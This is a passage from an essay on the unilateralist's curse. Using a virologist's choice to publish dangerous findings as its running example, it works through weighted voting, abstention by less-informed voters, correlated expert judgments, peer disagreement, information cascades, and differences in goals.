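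Nearly all the benefit of restraint in this pair comes from his holding back. If he holds back and she is naive, the group loses almost nothing. If he is naive, her best response raises the average gain by less than 0.001, because she cannot stop him from publishing.

The table also shows that the benefit of designating a decider depends on how the pair chooses one. Two naive agents gain exactly the average of what each would gain by deciding alone. Choosing the decider by a trait unrelated to judgment, such as height, would therefore do no better on average than if both were naive. With errors of 0.5 and 2, choosing the better judge raises the gain from 0.268 to 0.357.

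### Votes weighted by accuracy

If the members can communicate, they can use the weaker judges' evidence without letting any of them settle the matter alone. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, considers people who have the same objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. The authors proved that the best rule for such a group is always a weighted majority vote, as *Ranking of weighted majority rules* notes. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same result. If the two options are equally likely to be right and the members err independently, a member who is right with probability p should have a vote proportional to

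log(p/(1 − p)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds in favour of an option by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A member who is right half the time gets no weight, because log(1) is zero. With natural logarithms, a member who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94.

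Suppose one virologist is right 95% of the time and her five colleagues are each right 70% of the time. If she favours publication and all five oppose it, the chance that publication is good is only 22%, so she should give way. If even one colleague agrees with her, that chance is 60% and the group should publish.

This rule makes the group right 95.6% of the time, compared with 95% if she decides alone, so the five colleagues are worth consulting. Giving everyone an equal vote, with her opinion breaking ties, would make the group right 94.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than ignoring the colleagues.

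Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, also state the rule in terms of products. The group multiplies the odds of being right for everyone on each side and chooses the side with the larger product. Five people who are each right 70% of the time have combined odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. An expert with better odds than that, meaning an accuracy above about 98.6%, should decide alone, because her colleagues' opinions can change her confidence but not the decision.

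A larger group could outweigh even her judgment. Six unanimous dissenters of the same quality would outweigh an expert who is right 99% of the time, and nine would outweigh one who is right 99.9% of the time. Each tenfold reduction in the expert's error rate adds only about three to the number required. So even a very capable agent may have reason to defer if enough people independently disagree with it.

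A member's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence also depends on everyone else's. Shapley and Grofman illustrate this with three people whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%. The best rule is to let the third decide alone, because the other two have less weight combined. If the first improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, although the third person's accuracy has not changed.

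They also give an example in which weaker judges are useful as tie-breakers. In a group with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, one of the best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote with equal weights is right 87.7% of the time. If the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide by majority when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

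Equal votes can still be a reasonable substitute when nobody knows the weights. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) report that adding people who are less accurate than the existing average can make a majority more reliable, provided the newcomers are right more than half the time on average. They also report that, for one assumed spread of accuracy with an average between 59% and 77%, the majority is more likely to be right than the group's best member only in groups of up to about 11.

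The formula treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) also covers rules biased towards one option. Shapley and Grofman explain that such a bias changes the total weight required for a decision but not anyone's individual weight. Suppose publishing a harmful paper is ten times as bad as withholding a good one. The votes for publication must then outweigh the votes against by log(10), or 2.30. The 95% expert could no longer secure publication with one supporter and would need three of her five colleagues to agree. If she were opposed, all five together could not get the paper published. High stakes can therefore require an expert to seek more support before acting, while still letting her block the action alone.

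### Why the less informed should leave the decision to others

Most elections count all votes equally, so voters who know little cannot give their own vote less weight, but they can abstain. In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor and only 2.1 million on a proposed amendment to the state constitution, although the amendment came first on the ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) offers an explanation that does not depend on the effort of voting. A less-informed voter who shares the aims of better-informed voters may do more harm than good by voting.

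The introduction to "The Swing Voter's Curse" gives an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Everyone would prefer the alternative if its cost were low and the status quo if its cost were high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, which they think is probably better. One of their votes can then change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost were low. An uninformed voter whose vote is decisive should therefore want the alternative, despite having thought it 90% likely to be worse.

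The uninformed voters can't all switch to the alternative, because then each would have reason to switch back. The solution is for all of them to abstain. If they do, one uninformed vote can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by opposing that person, so it can only do harm.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general result is that uninformed voters who would otherwise be indifferent between the candidates strictly prefer to abstain. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, reported a mistake in the original proof, which they credited Bahar Leventoglu with finding, and gave a correct proof. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) found that human voters broadly behaved as the theory predicts.

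The full model also includes partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. Uninformed independents should then vote just often enough to cancel the larger partisan group's advantage, and otherwise abstain. In one example, 36% of the electorate always supports one candidate, 28% always supports the other, and the remaining 36% are independents, a tenth of whom know which candidate is better. About two-thirds of the independents abstain. If the uninformed independents can cancel the partisan advantage, a large election almost always elects the candidate the independents would want if they knew the facts.

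The mediocre scientist is in much the same position as an uninformed voter, but his silence doesn't always leave the decision to somebody better informed. If the virologist can publish, she can decide when he stays silent. If only he can publish, his silence prevents publication even if she favours it. An abstaining voter doesn't have this problem as long as informed people are voting.

Most people are neither perfectly informed nor completely ignorant, so *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) lets each citizen's accuracy lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. Each citizen knows her own accuracy and how accuracy varies across the electorate. The least accurate abstain, in deference to better judges. But moderately accurate people vote even in a very large electorate, where a great many others are better informed. Turnout in McMurray's simple examples settles at about 50% to 60%,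 and some of those who vote are less accurate than average. This turnout is also the best for the group, given that every vote counts equally.

Shapley and Grofman's five-member group shows how abstention can partly replace weighting. (The calculation is the author's.) With equal votes, the two 90% members and all three 60% members are right 87.7% of the time. If two of the 60% members abstain, the remaining three are right 91.8% of the time, close to the 92.7% reached with ideal weights. If the last 60% member also abstains, accuracy falls to 90%, because a coin toss then settles every disagreement between the two experts.

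The last 60% member should vote but should not publish alone. Her vote changes the result only if the two experts disagree, and in that case even weak evidence helps. If she could publish alone, her choice would matter only if both experts had stayed silent. If each expert would have published on a favourable signal, their silence shows that both signals were unfavourable, and the chance that publication is good is less than 2% even if her signal is favourable. Many agents are accurate enough to improve a group's decision without being accurate enough to make it alone.

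McMurray also found that giving one citizen better information makes her more willing to vote and her peers more willing to abstain. The two scientists' thresholds follow the same pattern. When both scientists' errors have a standard deviation of 1, both thresholds are 0.54. Halving the standard deviation of her errors alone lowers her threshold to 0.03 and raises his to 1.73.

### An expert who already knows what the others know

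Five dissenters can outweigh the 95% expert only because each has evidence that she lacks. Suppose instead that she ran all the experiments and her colleagues have read only a short summary of her results. Their opinions then depend on her data and any mistakes they made in reading the summary. If she has already drawn the right conclusions from the data, their disagreement gives her no further evidence about whether publication is good. She should still be 95% confident that she is right when all five oppose her, whereas independent dissent would have reduced her confidence to 22%.

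The two-person threshold model gives a similarly stark result if the colleague's signal is the virologist's signal with extra noise added, so that her errors still have a standard deviation of 0.5 and his still have one of 2. Once she knows her own signal, learning that his was low does not change her estimate, so her threshold is exactly zero. He should never publish, whatever his signal, because her silence means that her signal was unfavourable, and his contains no information that hers lacks. With independent errors, he would still publish on a strong enough signal.

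Both scientists still ask what to do assuming the other has not acted, but the question makes no difference to the perfectly rational scientist's decision. This is the clearest case for the weak reading of the claim over the strong one, because a perfectly rational agent with shared goals has no reason to be more cautious than it would be alone.

Real experts usually know some of what their colleagues know. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports a formula for how many independent judges a group of J judges is worth, if every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ:

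J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such judges can be more informative than two independent ones. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it applies only roughly to yes-or-no votes. But the 95% expert should give way only if she faces the equivalent of at least about 3.5 independent dissenters, and five colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may fall well short of that. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people with correlated judgments as a bloc and giving the bloc a single weight based on its overall accuracy.

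Their paper also includes a case in which unanimity is a bad sign. One of three people is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and each of the others is independently right with a probability above about 71%. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows that to decide how much weight to give dissent or agreement, an agent needs to know how the others formed their opinions as well as how many hold each one.

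### When only one agent can act

If the virologist is the only person able to publish, there is no unilateralist's curse. Nobody else's optimism can lead to publication, and she can infer nothing from her colleagues' silence. She should publish whenever her own evidence makes the expected value positive, even if she is the worst judge in the laboratory.

She may still have good reason to consult the others. In the model with errors of standard deviation 1, a lone agent gains 0.282 per decision. If she could also see the signals of four equally accurate colleagues, she would gain 0.364. Advice can help a poor judge even more. An agent whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 gains 0.178 alone, but 0.359 after learning the signal of someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

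What an agent can learn from another's silence therefore depends on whether the other could have acted. The mediocre colleague needed a signal of 7.35 when the expert could also publish. If she loses that ability, his threshold falls to zero because he can no longer infer from her silence that she thinks publication is a bad idea. This happens even though neither person's accuracy has changed. Her opinion would still be very valuable to him, so he should ask for it if he can.

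When an agent is unsure whether others can act, its threshold for acting lies between the one it would use if it were sure they couldn't and the one it would use if it were sure they could. For two equally accurate agents whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.21 if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other can act, compared with 0.54 if each is sure that the other can.

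An agent with unusual power might need less caution about the curse, because few others could have done the same thing. That doesn't improve its judgment or reduce the harm it could do. Even a sole decider, who may have no curse to correct for, can make a terrible decision if its evidence is poor.

### When the value depends on who acts

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever performs it. This may be nearly true of publishing dangerous details, since they become public whoever publishes them, but it isn't true of many other actions. For example, a vaccination programme that may save lives when experienced staff run it may discredit vaccination for years if it is run badly.

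Suppose that the expert would carry out an action properly, but her weaker colleague would make mistakes that reduce its value by 0.5. Suppose also that their errors in judging the action's value have standard deviations of 1 for her and 1.5 for him, and assume for now that if both act, her version prevails. By the author's calculation, the colleague's threshold rises from 1.67 to about 4.3, so he acts on fewer than 1% of occasions instead of 18%. The expert's threshold falls from 0.18 to almost zero. She now has a reason to act even if he would act too, because she can prevent him from doing it badly.

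The order in which they act may matter still more. If his version would replace hers, he can do damage even when she is also willing to act, so he can no longer ignore those cases. A very favourable signal makes him more confident that the action is worthwhile, but also that she will carry it out without his help. In this example, the second effect is strong enough that he should never act, however favourable his signal. An agent who can get in the way of a better one has a reason for restraint that does not depend on the curse.

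Conversely, an agent with mediocre judgment might be the best one to carry out a plan once somebody else has approved it. A skilled surgeon, for example, may be a poor judge of which patients need surgery. The agent's skill makes a justified action more valuable, but it doesn't make the agent's opinion about whether to act any more reliable. If the group can communicate, it can let its best judges decide whether to act and then give the task to whoever would perform it best.

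*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that when group members vary in reliability, acting alone is evidence that an agent is one of the less reliable members and will perform the action badly. Suppose that nine organisations each judge a harmful plan correctly 95% of the time and a tenth does so 70% of the time. If exactly one of the ten favours the plan, there is about a 48% chance that it is the weak organisation, compared with 10% for an organisation picked at random. An organisation that does not know its own accuracy and finds that nobody else wants to act should therefore become less confident in both its judgment and its ability to carry out the plan.

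## Theory: how far an agent can trust its own superiority and others' inaction

The virologist in the two-person model could follow her own signal because both scientists knew that she was the better judge. Real agents must estimate their own accuracy, and a mediocre scientist who thinks she is the best in the laboratory will also exempt herself from caution. She may also misread her colleagues' silence, which is evidence against publishing only if they considered publishing and decided against it.

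### Agents who think they are the exception

Suppose that five scientists in a field of 100 judge questions of this kind correctly 95% of the time, and know it. The other 95 are right 70% of the time, but 45 of them also believe that they are 95% accurate. Fifty scientists then hold this belief about themselves, and only one in ten of them is right. Their average accuracy is

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.5%.

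A scientist who knows only that she feels this sure of herself should therefore count herself as 72.5% accurate, which is little better than a peer. If she really were 95% accurate, she would still be more likely right than wrong when three colleagues with 70% accuracy independently disagreed with her. At 72.5%, she should narrowly favor her own judgment over that of one such colleague, but change her mind if two independently disagree. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.)

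Overconfidence on this scale is plausible. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Neither survey measured how well people judge risky actions, so they don't show how many scientists would wrongly exempt themselves.

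Exempting better judges from caution can do a lot of damage if everyone claims the exemption. Suppose a laboratory has ten members, one 95% accurate and nine 70% accurate, and all ten believe they are the expert. If only the real expert may act alone, the group publishes a harmful paper 5% of the time. If anyone who believes they are the expert may act alone, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7⁹, or about 96%.

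In the field of 100, about 14 of the 50 self-declared experts would favour any given harmful paper, and 98% of those who did would be overrating themselves.

### What a track record can establish

If a scientist has a checked record of her past judgments, it is a better guide to her accuracy than her own confidence. Suppose she starts with the one-in-ten chance of being 95% accurate. Each correct judgment multiplies the odds that she is that accurate by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Each mistake divides them by six, because a 70% accurate judge errs six times as often as a 95% accurate one.

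| Her record | Chance that she is a real expert | Accuracy she should assume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 72.5% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 18 right out of 20 | 43% | 80.7% |
| 19 right out of 20 | 86% | 91.5% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 98% | 94.5% |

The record has to be complete and concern similar questions. Cowen and Hanson observe that people asked to justify a high opinion of themselves usually cite something objective, such as a successful project, while their critics suspect wishful thinking. A scientist who remembers her ten successes but forgets her four failures will put herself in the wrong row of the table. Decisions about publishing a dangerous finding are rare, and their results may take years to appear, so most of her record will come from easier cases.

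A record that her colleagues can see is even more useful, because most of the benefit in the two-person model came from the weaker judge holding back, and he can hold back by the right amount only if he can tell that he is the weaker judge.

Cowen and Hanson make a similar point with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give her impression more weight. If they are unsure who sees better, they should combine what they know about that too, such as which of them wears glasses.

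An agent without a record could look for signs of self-deception. Cowen and Hanson list several that people commonly suggest, including self-interest, strong emotion, an inability to explain one's reasons and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. A scientist who would become famous by publishing should be suspicious of her own enthusiasm. But Cowen and Hanson warn that people can also deceive themselves when they apply these signs, by emphasizing whichever ones count against their opponents.

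### Whether rational agents can knowingly disagree

Aumann's theorem of 1976 implies that perfectly rational scientists wouldn't need an exemption if they could compare opinions, because they would end up agreeing. The theorem assumes that they have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. It also assumes that their current opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

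Suppose two scientists each have a signal that is 75% accurate, hers favourable to publication and his unfavourable. She announces that publication is 75% likely to be good. He infers that her signal was favourable, which cancels his own, so he announces 50%. He would have said 90% if his signal had been favourable, so she can infer that it was unfavourable and she moves to 50% as well, although neither has described any evidence to the other.

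The general proof considers every situation compatible with what the two commonly know. Suppose they commonly know that she says 75% and he says 25%. In each of these situations, her evidence leads her to 75%, so someone with her prior who knew only that one of these situations was real would also say 75%. By the same argument, someone with his prior and the same limited knowledge would say 25%. But their priors are the same, so the two answers cannot differ.

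Agreement of this kind need not be a compromise. If her signal is 95% accurate, his is 70% accurate, and the two conflict, both scientists should end up 89% confident that she is right. The theorem therefore doesn't support the strong reading, on which everyone should defer to about the same degree. It is also of limited use in a unilateralist situation, where a scientist often knows that her colleagues haven't acted but not how confident they are.

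The main dispute is about the common prior. Aumann thought that rational people's opinions should differ only because their information does. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, supports common priors by asking where different ones could come from. He imagines what each person would believe before learning which prior they would receive, and requires their actual prior to fit those earlier beliefs. A person with an unusual prior must then think that her prior would have been different only if the facts had been different too, and that other people's priors follow the facts only insofar as they vary with her own.

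This is hard to believe about most differences in temperament. Suppose the virologist leans towards publication because she inherited an optimistic disposition, while her brother, who works in the same laboratory, inherited a pessimistic one. Under the ordinary rules of inheritance, the siblings had the same chance of inheriting each disposition, and which one they got didn't depend on how dangerous the virus is. On Hanson's argument, she can't rationally keep the part of her disagreement with him that comes from this difference.

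The best argument on the other side starts with the fact that apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, which a common prior would make impossible. The economist Stephen Morris, quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), made this point. A critic can add that everyone has to start reasoning from some prior. Hanson's beliefs about genes and upbringing also depend on one, so a prior's arbitrary origin cannot by itself be a reason to abandon it.

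Lederman disputes a premise that both sides usually accept by constructing cases in which people share a prior, respond correctly to true evidence and know each other's opinions, yet still disagree. This can happen because Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of certain facts about the agents, including which prior they share and that each updates on it correctly. Two flawless scientists might therefore keep disagreeing because neither can be sure that the other is flawless. Cowen and Hanson accept that such doubts leave room for disagreement but argue that a small doubt can justify only a small difference of opinion.

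They think most real disagreement instead arises because people assume, without evidence, that they reason better than others. John believes he reasons better than Mary, but he also thinks that if he had been Mary, he would have believed the reverse. People criticize this attitude in others while keeping it themselves. If every member of a group has such a prior, the group will misuse an exemption from caution for better judges, whether or not the prior is irrational. In the laboratory of ten self-declared experts, the chance of publishing a harmful paper is 96% either way.

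### How far to yield to a peer

Philosophers have argued about a narrower case, in which two people have the same evidence, regard each other as equally good judges and still reach opposite conclusions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, that each should think the other just as likely as themselves to be right.

Elga's main argument is about two friends who judge a horse race. They consider themselves equally reliable, but one is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, the disagreement alone would give her some evidence that she is the better judge. After ten such races, she could conclude that she had been right about seven times and her friend about three, even though nobody had ever checked a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, and a scientist who wanted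 to act alone could not rely on a track record built this way.

Elga admits that the equal weight view has awkward consequences of its own. It seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, because their intelligent friends disagree about it. Somebody with 99 peers would also have to give her own careful study of the evidence only a hundredth of the weight.

Elga calls the rival position the right-reasons view and associates it with the philosopher Thomas Kelly. It starts from the fact that at most one of the two has read the evidence correctly. On this view, if the virologist has correctly seen that the data support publication and an equally able colleague has made a mistake, she may keep her conclusion and he should change his. Giving their opinions equal weight seems to ignore what the data support. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* raises a related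 objection about two peers who make the same irrational judgment. The equal-weight view should not imply that their agreement makes the judgment rational.

But the right-reasons view is little help to a group deciding who may act alone, because the colleague who made the slip also believes he has read the data correctly. If everyone who believes this goes ahead, the group is back to naive action. A person can accept Kelly's account of what it is rational to believe and still follow a norm that restrains her actions.

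Some disagreements seem to show that the other person has made a mistake. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get shares of $43 and $45. Neither has a good reason to prefer her own answer. But if one of them had said $450, more than the whole bill, the other could surely dismiss that answer.

Elga can allow for this, because his rule depends on how likely a person would have thought each side was to be right before working through the disputed question. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* discusses this version of the rule. The friend could have said in advance that an answer larger than the bill would be wrong, just as Elga says he would stop trusting a weather forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. Bogardus (2009), in *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, also defends equal weight but finds both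 Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such cases unsatisfactory.

For the virologist, this means deciding how much to trust each colleague before she sees who agrees with her. She may discount a colleague's opinion because he was ill or read the wrong file, but not merely because he opposes publication. The same rule lets her favour her own opinion if she had good evidence beforehand that she was the better judge, since Elga extends his view to superiors and inferiors as well as peers.

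### What silence reveals

Everything so far assumes that the others have an opinion about the action. In many unilateralist situations, an agent observes only that nobody has acted. The others may have judged the action harmful, or they may never have thought of it. They may also have different goals, which the next section discusses.

Suppose one scientist in the earlier laboratory of 15, where signals are 75% accurate, has a favourable signal and sees that her 14 colleagues are silent. Each of them would have published on a favourable signal, but only if the question had occurred to them. How much she can infer from their silence depends heavily on how likely the question was to occur to them.

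| Chance that each colleague considered publishing | Chance that publication is good |
|---|---|
| 100% | less than one in a million |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 0% | 75% |

She should publish if the chance is below about 15%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each scientist also publishes on about 15% of favourable signals. The calculation is the same because a colleague's inaction is equally uninformative whether they never considered publishing or held back at random.

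The table assumes that each colleague came across the question independently. If instead either all 14 considered it or none did, with equal probability, she should put the chance that publication is good at almost 75%. Even for a harmful paper, 14 independent judges would all receive unfavourable signals less than 2% of the time, so if all 14 are silent, they probably never considered the question.

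Sometimes others could not have judged the action. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot assess whether to release a dangerous finding without knowing what it is, and telling them would release it. They suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the finding. This is better than treating ignorance as opposition, but optimistic experts may assume that outsiders would share their optimism.

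An agent who wants to act will also find it convenient to believe that nobody else has considered the action. Some people who appear never to have considered it may have rejected it long ago. Asking them is usually safer, unless doing so would reveal the secret.

### Copied silence and shared mistakes

People who have considered an action may still contribute little evidence if they relied on one another. Suppose the 15 scientists consider publication one at a time, and each can see that those before her declined. Each bases her decision on her own signal and whatever the earlier decisions reveal, and follows her own signal if the evidence is evenly balanced.

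If the first scientist declines, her signal must have been unfavourable. The second would have published on a favourable signal, so if she declines too, hers was also unfavourable. The third now knows of two unfavourable signals, which outweigh her own even if it is favourable, so she declines whatever she has seen. Her decision reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth scientist is in the same position, as is everyone after her. Only the first two of the fourteen decisions to decline contain any information. Economists call this an information cascade.

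An agent can be justified in breaking a cascade if her judgment is more accurate than that of the agents before her. Suppose the fifteenth scientist has a favourable signal. If it is 75% accurate, like the others', there is a 25% chance that publication is good, and she should decline as they did. If it is 95% accurate, the chance is 68% and she should publish. But if she mistook the 14 earlier refusals for independent judgments, she would put the odds at about 250,000 to one against publication being good.

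Cascades can also make a vote less accurate. If the 15 scientists vote aloud in turn and reason in this way, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% in a secret ballot.

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle of conformity. A reader's comment on it describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. The remaining 10% follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong. The guru's followers are a huge majority by head count, but they contribute only one independent opinion. The commenter also worries that pressure to conform destroys the variety of opinion that makes agreement informative, and recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

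Even people who never consult each other can make the same mistake, for instance because they all rely on the same faulty test. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters' errors have no such common cause. Bostrom and colleagues cite Krishna Ladha's 1992 study of correlated votes for the claim that majority voting can still work when votes are somewhat correlated.

Correlated errors make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose each of the 15 scientists receives a signal that is 75% accurate, and that 20% of the time they all receive the same signal. Otherwise their signals are independent. Any two scientists' errors then have a correlation of 0.2, and the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% if the signals were always independent. This is still much better than the 25% error rate of one scientist deciding alone. But adding members can never reduce the majority's error rate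 below 5%, because everyone receives the same wrong signal that often. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 12.5%.

Correlation has a larger effect on the evidence from silence. Suppose a scientist with an independent, favourable signal faces 14 naive colleagues whose signals are correlated in this way. If all 14 are silent, the chance that publication is good is 48%, compared with less than one in a million when the colleagues were independent. The 14 silences together are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because people who share a source are much more likely to all agree than people who judge separately.

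The scientist has to be sure that her evidence doesn't come from the same source as her colleagues'. If they all used the same faulty test, their agreement with her gives her no reassurance.

### Options that nobody else has judged

A very capable agent is more likely than others to think of something new. The virologist might realize that she could publish half of her data, which would help vaccine developers but be useless to an attacker. If none of her colleagues has thought of this, their inaction is no evidence against it, and she has no reason to make the usual adjustment for it.

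She is then like an agent who decides alone, and she can still be wrong. Suppose only one in ten ingenious schemes of this kind is good. A favourable signal that is 75% accurate raises the chance to 25%. If her signals are 95% accurate, the chance is 68%, but her record on familiar problems may not show that she is this accurate about unfamiliar ones. Nobody has tested the scheme, and any fatal flaw may lie outside her field.

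An agent who has seen a possibility her colleagues missed often has only a temporary advantage. Once she describes the scheme, they can judge it, and if they still object, she has their independent opinions, which she could not infer from their silence. If she can describe it without releasing the dangerous details, she has little reason to act before hearing what they think.

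## Theory: what differences in goals do to the argument

A colleague who stays silent may think that publication would do more harm than good, or he may have different goals. The virologist can treat his silence as evidence against publishing only if he shares her goals. If he doesn't, she loses much of her reason to doubt her judgment, though she may have other reasons to hold back.

### Where the argument needs shared goals

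The virologist doesn't need to know what the others want to suppose that none of them has published, because a rival's publication would make her own choice irrelevant just as a friend's would. But they must share her goals if she is to treat their inaction as a sign that publishing is bad.

Take a group of five in which one scientist has a favourable signal and her four colleagues have stayed silent. All five signals are 75% accurate, and publication was as likely to be good as bad beforehand. The colleagues are naive, so any who share her goal would have published on a favourable signal. Let q be the probability that a colleague would have abstained whatever his signal, because he has other goals. He might care only about keeping his job, for example. He then stays silent with probability 0.25 + 0.75q if publication is good and 0.75 + 0.25q if it is bad, so the odds that publication is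 good are

3 × [(0.25 + 0.75q)/(0.75 + 0.25q)]⁴.

(The calculations in this section are the author's own.)

| Chance that each colleague would have abstained anyway | Chance that publication is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 75% |

If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, she should publish once q exceeds about 57%. The calculation is the same as for colleagues who may never have considered the question, and the threshold again rises with the size of the group, reaching about 85% with 14 silent colleagues.

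The figures in the table apply when each colleague has his own reasons for staying silent. If all four instead work for a company that she thinks is 50% likely to have forbidden publication, the chance that publication is good is 70% rather than 44%, because one order from the company would explain all four silences.

An opponent's silence can even be evidence in favor of publishing. Suppose three of the colleagues share her goal and the fourth wants the opposite, so he would publish if he thought that publishing would mostly help attackers. His silence suggests that he expects it to help defenders. The other three colleagues' silence lowers the probability that publication is good to 10%, and his raises it to 25%.

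### Conflicting interests

Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 working paper that when interests conflict, self-interested agents can damage the common good in two ways. An agent may gain from an action that harms everybody else, or it may overestimate how much it will gain.

In the original model, five naive agents take an action with a value of −1 about 58% of the time. If each also expects a personal gain of 0.5 from acting, perhaps in fame, they take it 84% of the time. Perfect judgment would stop agents with shared goals from ever taking a harmful action, but agents who expected the personal gain would still take every action that harmed the group by less than 0.5.

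Real decisions often reflect both interests and honest estimates of the common good, as vetoes in the United Nations Security Council do. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. Later, the United States blocked resolutions criticizing Israel, and Russia and China blocked resolutions on the conflict in Syria. Bostrom and colleagues think some of these vetoes may reflect different estimates of the common good. When the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, for example, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

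Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, model committees with this mixture of motives. Each member knows its own bias exactly but has imperfect information about which option is better by a standard all members accept.

An observer who sees only the veto can't tell which of the two motives led to it, and should therefore give it less weight as evidence. If a member judges resolutions correctly 75% of the time and votes honestly, its veto is 3-to-1 evidence that the resolution is bad. If there is a 50% chance that the member would have vetoed the resolution regardless of merit, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1.

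The government casting the veto is in a better position, because it may know its own motives. If it really believes that a resolution would harm the peace talks, other members' support for the resolution is a reason to reconsider, and the argument for restraint in using the veto applies to it. If it is protecting an ally, their support gives it little reason to think it has misjudged its own interest.

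### The same values with different costs of error

People who agree about which outcomes are good may differ in how much risk they will accept. Under the strict definition they don't share goals, but they can still learn a good deal from one another.

In this example, publication is worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each scientist's signal equals that value plus a normal error with standard deviation 1. The virologist's own signal makes her 75% confident that publication is good. She has one silent colleague, who is naive and acts whenever his own evidence meets his standard.

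| How her colleague weighs the two mistakes | Strength of his silence as evidence against publication | Her chance that publication is good |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a bad paper is ten times as bad as withholding a good one | 1.8 to 1 | 63% |
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 5.3 to 1 | 36% |
| Withholding a good paper is ten times as bad as publishing a bad one | 28 to 1 | 10% |

An agent learns little from a timid colleague's silence, because he would have stayed silent in most cases anyway. A bold colleague would have published on quite weak evidence, so his silence suggests that his evidence was very bad. A difference in goals can therefore strengthen the reason for caution as well as weaken it. An agent who is bolder than everyone else in the group should discount their silence somewhat, but one whose colleagues usually take more risks than she does should take their silence very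 seriously.

Sharing evidence doesn't settle disagreements about how much risk to accept. If everyone in a laboratory agrees that publication is 80% likely to be good, a scientist who requires 75% will publish and one who requires 90% will object. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* predicts that the members of a group who are least averse to risk will act alone most often, and that the damage will be greater if they also tend to carry out their plans badly.

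### Different moral views

Suppose two scientists agree on every fact about the virus. The first thinks the lives a vaccine would save in fifty years count as much as lives today, and the second thinks they count for less. Whether the second scientist's objection should make the first doubt herself depends on whether their moral views are attempts to answer the same question.

If there is one correct answer to the moral question and each agent has a fallible estimate of it, the argument for caution still applies, but to moral errors as well as factual ones. For five agents with no prior idea of an action's value and factual errors of standard deviation 1, the best threshold was 1.16. If they also make independent moral errors of the same size, their total error has a standard deviation of about 1.41 and the threshold rises to 1.64. A scientist who was certain of all the facts would still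 need to allow for the chance that her own ethics are mistaken.

The argument fails if moral views are not estimates of a common standard. Two agents' values can then differ as their tastes in food do, and the difference is no evidence that either is mistaken. One agent can still learn from the other's silence what he believes about the facts, but less reliably, because his values also affect what he does.

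An agent may be unsure which of these accounts of morality is right. She is then like the scientist whose colleagues may all be under the same company's orders. If there is no common standard, the moral part of every colleague's objection fails as evidence for the same reason, so she shouldn't treat each objection as an independent chance that somebody has found a real moral error.

Agents who sincerely pursue "the common good" can still have different goals. Bostrom and colleagues allow that some initiatives might be valuable in themselves, and one agent may value an untouched landscape for its own sake while another does not.

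### Not knowing whether goals are shared

Agents often have to guess what others want. Silence is a clue, because a colleague who would never have published is more likely to be silent than one who was open to it. If the virologist initially thinks a colleague is equally likely to share her goal or to abstain regardless, his silence raises the chance that he would have abstained regardless to about 67%, before she considers her own signal. The formula for the group of five already includes this effect, so she should enter her initial 50%, because entering 67% would count his silence twice.

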